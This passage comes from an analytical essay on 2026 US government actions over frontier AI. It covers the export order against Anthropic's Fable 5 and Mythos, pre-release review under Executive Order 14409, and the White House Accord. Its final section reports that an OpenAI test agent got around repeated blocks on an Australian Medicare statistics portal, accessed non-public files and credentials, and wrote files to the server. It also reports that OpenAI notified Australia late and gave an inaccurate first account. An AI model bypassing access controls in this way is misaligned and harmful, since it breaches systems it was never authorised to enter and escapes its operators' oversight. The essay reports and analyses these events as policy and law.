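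Anthropic said on 12 June that the researchers had found only a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models had found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. It also reported that every model it tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that exploit.

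Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back, ran these tests. But it did the review with Amazon and the government, so an outright false claim is unlikely, and nobody has published evidence against it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work also rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the work defensive research.

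The government may have had other reasons. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler about a news report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers think Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the company improved them.

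The government has a better argument than the one Sacks made. In April Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. No model has ever proved impossible to jailbreak, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 probably will not be the first. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, concludes that if Mythos is such a big risk, then Fable 5 potentially is too. Anthropic responds that it used several layers of defence, so an attacker who gets past one filter gains little and is likely to be noticed. It is reasonable to expect this, but the defences may face attacks nobody has tried yet, and the Amazon report could not settle whether they would hold.

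### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter for the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before.

The formal conditions were vaguer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic would work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not elaborate. In his letter of 30 June, DW reports, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, deal with them and cooperate with the government.

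Anthropic published a more specific list of its own:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help with the testing.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
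- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The company had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so some of this expanded an existing practice. None of it obliges Anthropic to wait for approval, but a developer that has just lost its best product for nineteen days may feel less free to release the next one over an official's objection. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while facing the risk of another shutdown.

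### The statute, the letter and the two provisions

The order's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover commodities, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Ordinarily BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether they need a licence for a given country.

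BIS can skip that process by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not review the letter to Anthropic, and Kessler said that such letters do not need their sign-off.

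Lutnick applied the order to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. If using a model does not release it, the rule does not apply.

The letter cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Act and authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model could well be one. But in a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress read the next paragraph of the section as requiring public notice and consultation between agencies before officials identify such a technology. If they are right, Lutnick skipped a step the Act requires.

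The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, does allow private letters. BIS can apply it to any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain the item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but the law firm found no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

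Lutnick could have defended the order's breadth as a precaution, since a Russian officer can sign up from Portugal under a false name. That risk would justify strict identity checks on customers, and perhaps a temporary halt while Anthropic introduced them. It less clearly justifies requiring a licence for a Canadian engineer whose employer already knows who she is.

### Weights, outputs and access

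Even if Fable 5 is a controlled item and both provisions apply, Commerce must still show that Anthropic exports something when a person in Toronto types a question and gets an answer. Whether Anthropic does so depends on what crosses the border.

If Anthropic sent the model's weights to Toronto, it would clearly be exporting, because the weights are the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list and limited chip exports by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, and has not enforced it. So no list covered Fable 5's weights in June 2026, although BIS can send an "is informed" letter even about an unlisted item. The bigger difficulty for Commerce is that a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's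 servers. Rozenshtein observes that a control on them would hardly affect customers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The outputs do cross the border. If a model explains how to build a tool for attacking computers, the explanation may itself count as technology, and the user clearly receives it. This is perhaps the government's most promising theory, but it does not match the order. Lutnick restricted the models, not dangerous answers, and he did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. Most people were using Fable 5 for ordinary work such as programming. To justify banning all outputs because a few were dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those from the rest, which the parties disputed.

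That leaves access, which is what Lutnick restricted. BIS had told companies in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the software or the technology behind it. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points to a 2016 BIS rule, under which potential access to technology is not a release because nothing has been revealed. Fable 5's users never saw its weights, design or source code.

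The essay also compares the model with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source. Someone who can only question a model has even less to work with than someone who has object code. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, however, because a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. For the user in Toronto, the better argument is that Anthropic sent no software at all.

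Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic could hardly deny the danger, since it has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied Claude's abilities this way. Commerce would argue that if enough access lets a rival rebuild much of what the model can do, access amounts to release. This is a good argument for limiting bulk use by Chinese laboratories, but it is weaker as a reading of the regulations, because the rival gets an imitation and not the weights, and because one customer asking ordinary questions distils nothing. If the possibility of laborious copying were enough, it would be hard to see why object code should be exempt.

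Commerce would also have trouble with the exception for published software, which exempts widely disseminated software from the regulations. If the government insists that letting people use a model amounts to transferring it, then Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to the public, and the exception might apply even though the model stayed on Anthropic's own servers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

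Five months earlier, on 12 January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would address this gap by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish under the Act of 2018. It would apply when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the commerce secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

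The sponsors were thinking mostly about chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in a data centre in another country, and the existing rules do not stop it. Michael Lawler of New York said in the debate that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). One of his co-sponsors said the bill was aimed at users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, although its definition of remote access covers any foreign person.

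Critics of the Fable 5 order cited this debate, arguing that if 369 members thought BIS needed a new law to control remote use, Lutnick probably did not already have that power. The vote is good evidence of how people understood the law in January, but it does not bind a court. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and a single chamber cannot settle what a 2018 Act means. The bill went to the Senate banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and on 25 June the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging senators to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

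The administration had few better options. It could have used the sanctions law that the Treasury enforces, under which the United States already bars the supply of certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has forbidden the president to use that law against "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. BIS could also have published a control on models above a stated level of capability, using a category it keeps for new technologies, as Mayer Brown suggests for the future. Such a control would have made the standard public and the same for every developer, though it would not have settled whether remote use is an export.

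As the law stood in June, the government had a strong claim to control the weights, a possible claim over some dangerous outputs, and a weak claim over ordinary use. The order depended mostly on the claim over ordinary use.

### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

Anthropic complied and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It said it had lost overnight the tool at the centre of its work and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

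Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. This second claim was weaker, because the ban on restricting such materials is in the sanctions law, which Lutnick had not cited.

No judge ruled on the dispute because Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Legion's law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with the encryption rules and *The Progressive*, the government had backed off first. An order that lasts less than three weeks is especially hard to test in court, and even a ruling as quick as the one the steel companies got in 1952 would have come far too late for Legion.

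The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June were the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists their twelve questions. They asked which laws the department relied on, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, whether freely available models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to get the order lifted. They requested an answer by 26 June. Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 that day, but he does not appear to have published an answer.

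Kessler indirectly answered a few of the questions when he testified in July. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also warned other developers that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Threatening developers who stay out of a voluntary process is a familiar form of informal pressure, though officials seldom admit to it before a congressional committee.

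### A fast order without a stated standard

The order achieved its purpose within hours. A single letter cut off every foreign user, and no customer had a copy of the model to keep using. The order was also easy to reverse, and Anthropic switched the models back on when Lutnick changed his mind.

But the order affected far more people than it named. Americans also lost access to the models, as did organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Axios reports that allies abroad lost some of their ability to defend themselves. The shutdown probably didn't deny attackers much. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers did could have used a Chinese model that weekend.

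Nobody outside the government knows what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Hoefer describes two that Lutnick might have had in mind. Under the first, officials would ask whether a model gives an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong defence on that test for Fable 5, though not necessarily for Mythos 5. Under the second, officials could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other available models had the same ability, which would put nearly every frontier model at risk of restriction.

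The case for the broader rule is stronger than its critics admit, because a government that waits for proof may act too late. But Lutnick had time to tell Anthropic what was wrong, because officials can wait a few days for better evidence about a hosted model and still shut it off, as long as no one has stolen or distilled it in the meantime.

Without published reasons, outsiders also could not rule out a grudge. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This does not show that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the quick settlement suggests that he wanted the problem fixed. Anthropic was not objecting to government power as such. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous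 models after an independent assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

OpenAI seems to have taken the Fable 5 order into account when it released its new model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at officials' request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Commerce Department thus influenced a second company's release without sending it an order.

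### A model still in training

Lutnick's letter named two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training their successor. Nothing in export law would have stopped its American staff from working on it in an American data centre. Suppose, though, that he had sent a similar letter about a model halfway through training.

With no customers to cut off, the order would have fallen on the people building the model. An engineer who works with the weights or the training code receives the technology, so the doubts about remote use mostly disappear, and the deemed-export rule applies to foreign engineers much as it would in a chip company. Anthropic would have had to take them off the project until it got licences for them. It would also have needed a licence to move the weights to a data centre abroad.

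Under such a policy, a company could still develop frontier models with its citizens and permanent residents. Albergotti's view that the policy might make developing them illegal, given how many foreigners work on them, is therefore too strong. The company would still lose a lot of expertise at once, and Rozenshtein expects that developers would then find it very hard to recruit abroad. A developer that could not sell the finished model to foreigners might also decide that training it was not worth the cost.

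Licences would give the government more leverage, because officials could delay applications or approve them with conditions on security and testing. A company that depended heavily on foreign researchers would have to negotiate, while one with an all-American team could ignore the licensing rules. This is an odd way to decide which dangerous projects to slow down, because what a model can do doesn't depend on the nationality of the staff.

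Officials would also need to know that the model existed. They knew about Mythos well before June because Anthropic had let federal agencies try it, though no federal licence required it to.

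## Government review of AI models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, but does not require them to. By the end of the month, OpenAI had nevertheless cut back a launch at officials' request, and critics soon argued that the government was licensing AI models without admitting it.

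### Executive Order 14409

The order followed months of argument within the administration. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April had alarmed some officials, who worried about hacking, while others feared reviews would slow American companies down. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the signing at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The version he signed in June allows up to 30 days.

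The procedure is in section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian government networks sixty days to set up a process with three steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
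2. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, even while still working on it.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

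The NSA has the expertise to judge a model's hacking skills, but it also spies on foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. The order calls for limits on how officials may use the models they receive but does not set any. On 5 June, Trump also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The government will therefore sometimes review a model it also wants to buy.

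Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Trump gave up little with this clause. As Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. The clause also covers only section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick could therefore use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, though doing so went against its spirit.

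Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same shortly before the order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued at the time that sharing models with CAISI a few weeks before release would need no new law. The order moved the decision about which models matter to an intelligence agency and made the test secret.

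### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

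OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released only a limited preview, and Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI gave different accounts of how much control officials had during those twelve days. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give officials a veto over each customer. His account is probably more accurate, because he was talking to the people who would have to run the preview.

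Neither version fits the executive order very well. The benchmark and the framework were not due until August, so officials had no finished threshold to measure GPT-5.6 against. The order provides for early government access and a joint choice of partners, but it contains no procedure for asking a company to postpone a public launch.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start using the framework. The announcement also left open the industry's questions that Hess (2026) had listed a few days earlier in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, including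 how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. It does not appear to have leaked. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, also asks whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments, which matters to allies that want to test American models themselves. Several senators have asked the administration for details.

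If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to score below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish how long a review takes, how they choose trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions.

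Outsiders also cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. Tech Policy Press warns against defining risky models by the computing power used to train them, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and further training can make a finished model more dangerous. It proposes treating any threshold, public or classified, as a first screen, after which officials would test for dangerous abilities, look for changes made after the initial training, and consider how the company plans to release the model. Only people who have seen the framework know whether it includes these checks.

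### The White House Accord

During the summer, AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems. A review before release does little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that covers training. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

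Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for the commitments.

| Commitment | Target date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
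| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the team's and the auditor's reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. According to Crowell & Moring, the signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a signatory that misled people about its commitments, for example by claiming an audit it never commissioned, could still face a case. Keeping the commitments may also raise antitrust concerns, because the companies agreed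 to meet regularly and set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The Force adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) at its first meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

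The Force's four main jobs are to commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, follow up on the Accord, coordinate law enforcement, and design a system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. None of these jobs includes approving or blocking a model. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said afterwards that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the Justice Department's own task force, which was set up to coordinate AI cases and work with Clayton's group.

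The Force's leaders nevertheless began by warning all AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated", although they had yet to design the system for notifying them (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Stan reports that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's blacklisting, will lead the work on the notification system, so Anthropic may have to report its failures through a system he built.

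### Is this licensing?

Strictly speaking, the framework is not mandatory. OpenAI would not have broken the law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and a developer that ignores the framework commits no offence. The administration can cite section 3(c) and point out that it cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. In its view, the administration now sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and determines when companies may release them to the public.

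The timing supports this argument, since Altman told his staff about the government's request twelve days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers may well have doubted that the letter was lawful, but the company was about to launch its main product and could not wait for a court to agree. In July Kessler made the threat explicit for developers who stayed out of the voluntary process.

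The government's request very probably affected OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had originally planned an open launch and Altman said publicly that he regretted the change. But OpenAI's compliance alone does not prove that it felt threatened. It may have shared the government's concern, or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. Developers also sometimes hold back dangerous models on their own. According to Mondaq, Anthropic initially gave Mythos to only about 50 organisations, before there was any executive order.

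This evidence suggests that officials can threaten to use something like a veto, although no statute clearly gives them one. However, one staggered launch is weak evidence of a permanent system. A better test will come when a developer refuses a request, or when officials want to delay a model for months rather than days.

The arrangement has several advantages. Officials got a limited release of GPT-5.6 within days, whereas Congress might have needed years to pass a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access may help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible misuse before the public gets a model. Trusted partners also get time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Officials who have tested a model depend less on second-hand reports, which were the main source of confusion over Fable 5. These benefits seem to justify a twelve-day wait, although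 Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

The Congressional Research Service also says the reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The government would also store sensitive details about the most capable models on its own computer systems, which would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

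Developers' biggest problem is that they cannot find out in advance what will satisfy the government. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, ask for reasons if officials refuse, and appeal. The executive order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. The 30-day limit doesn't help much, because it restricts how long officials have early access but does not oblige them to clear a model at the end.

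Officials can also treat competitors differently without explaining why. Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. The difference may have been justified, since Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But without published criteria, nobody can check whether officials would have issued OpenAI a binding order if it had been in Anthropic's position.

The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, and the example is partisan. But the James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, warned before the order that later administrations would use any choke point for AI models as a political tool.

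The critics disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing through CAISI. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure and court review. The White House could publish its trusted-partner criteria and review deadlines without waiting for Congress.

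## OpenAI's agents and the Australian government

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was still training and testing got past the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal. A government review before release would not have covered the model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. As with the *Alabama*, the problem originated with a private company in a friendly state, but this time apparently no human had intended it.

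### Twelve weeks of silence

OpenAI had asked the model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was running as an agent, so it could browse and act on the internet without a person approving each step. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products.

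On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which held aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the agent had met repeated blocks, found a way around them, and accessed both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). It had also written files to the server. Neither officials nor OpenAI found evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records. OpenAI later identified activity at three more Australian bodies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents seem to have obtained only public material.

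OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident when it reviewed earlier training and testing, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). But the government received its first notice of the incident only on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public.

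Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australian officials added to the delay, though much less than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's first account was also wrong on an important point. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Eighteen days later, in its public apology, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Australia could not easily have checked either version, because the records of the agent's actions were on OpenAI's computers.

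Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry into AI on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

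### Was it an American act?

Australia would have had little chance of holding the United States responsible for the intrusion itself. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials instructed, directed or controlled its research into skin medicines. OpenAI's government contracts and its voluntary safety testing with the Commerce Department would not change this.

Lawyers could treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does is the conduct of whoever runs it. Or they could argue that when an agent does something its operator neither ordered nor expected, the operator has not acted, and the only legal question should be whether the operator was careless. The choice does not affect American responsibility for the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI is a private company on either view.

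Whether a government is running the agent matters a great deal. Suppose the NSA was testing a model on its own computers under the June executive order, and the model broke into an Australian site. If the model is a tool, the intrusion is an act of the United States, because the NSA is part of the state. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles supports this, since it makes a state responsible for its agencies' acts even when they exceed their authority. The United States could reply that Article 7 concerns officials who disobey, and that malfunctioning software is more like a truck whose brakes fail. Treating the intrusion as an act of the United States seems better, because otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by giving its software vaguer instructions and more freedom.

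Besides being attributable to a state, the intrusion must break an obligation, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer does. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that remote operations on computers abroad are not unlawful in themselves. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule against entering another state's computers beyond the ban on coercive intervention in its affairs. In 2019 France took the view that a state violates French sovereignty when it penetrates French systems. A state that did what OpenAI's agent did would have broken the law on the French view, but probably not on the British view, since copying health statistics coerces nobody.

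### What Washington knew

Australia has a better argument under due diligence, which concerns the government's own failure to act. The argument depends heavily on dates.

There is no sign that anyone in Washington knew in June that an OpenAI model was entering Australian systems. Australia could argue that the United States should have supervised its AI developers more closely, and that a lack of legal powers is no excuse. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers on how existing law applies to cyber operations, rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against unknown threats. Its experts thought a state had to act once it knew, or should have known, about a particular operation from its territory that would seriously harm another state.

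By August some American officials knew about the general danger. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general accused OpenAI of letting an experimental model enter several computer networks "without reasonable controls or oversight". Their knowledge counts as the United States' knowledge under international law, because the law of state responsibility treats the officials of a federation's member states as organs of the whole state. But this may not be enough, because the letter was about Hugging Face, and Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case because it must have known about the particular minefield.

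Australia would therefore have to argue that American officials should have asked OpenAI in July or August which other systems its agents had entered. It is not public whether anyone did. Officials who asked directly after 12 August could have learned the answer four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

The intrusion had ended by the time Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Due diligence could then require the United States to make sure that OpenAI had stopped the activity, preserve the evidence and take reasonable steps to prevent a repetition. Under the Geneva tribunal's standard, which requires care in proportion to risk, the United States would be in a much weaker position after a second intrusion of the same kind than after the first.

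The United States would probably deny that it owed any such duty, since it has not publicly accepted a binding one for computer networks. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to end such an act if it knows about it and can stop it. The harm was also slight, and the *Tallinn Manual* would have required serious consequences. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive".

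### An intrusion nobody intended

OpenAI said it "did not intend for this activity to occur", according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Lack of intent helps the company more than it would help a state. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so a state that enters a foreign system by accident can still be responsible if the rule it broke does not require intent. In due diligence cases, responsibility depends on whether the government took reasonable precautions.

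Australia's federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data only if someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently intended a search of published statistics. Prosecutors can sometimes establish a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. They would normally still have to show that an employee or other legal representative committed the act, and an AI agent is neither.

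No court has considered whether OpenAI broke Australian law. In September government sources thought it unlikely that the company had, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026), which cites Australia's ABC. The Australian Federal Police later said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not directly answer (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

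### The Australian review

Albanese had announced an urgent review by several agencies, led by his own department. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the report and its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders cannot check this claim, and it is odd given that Australian agencies learned of the breach from OpenAI.

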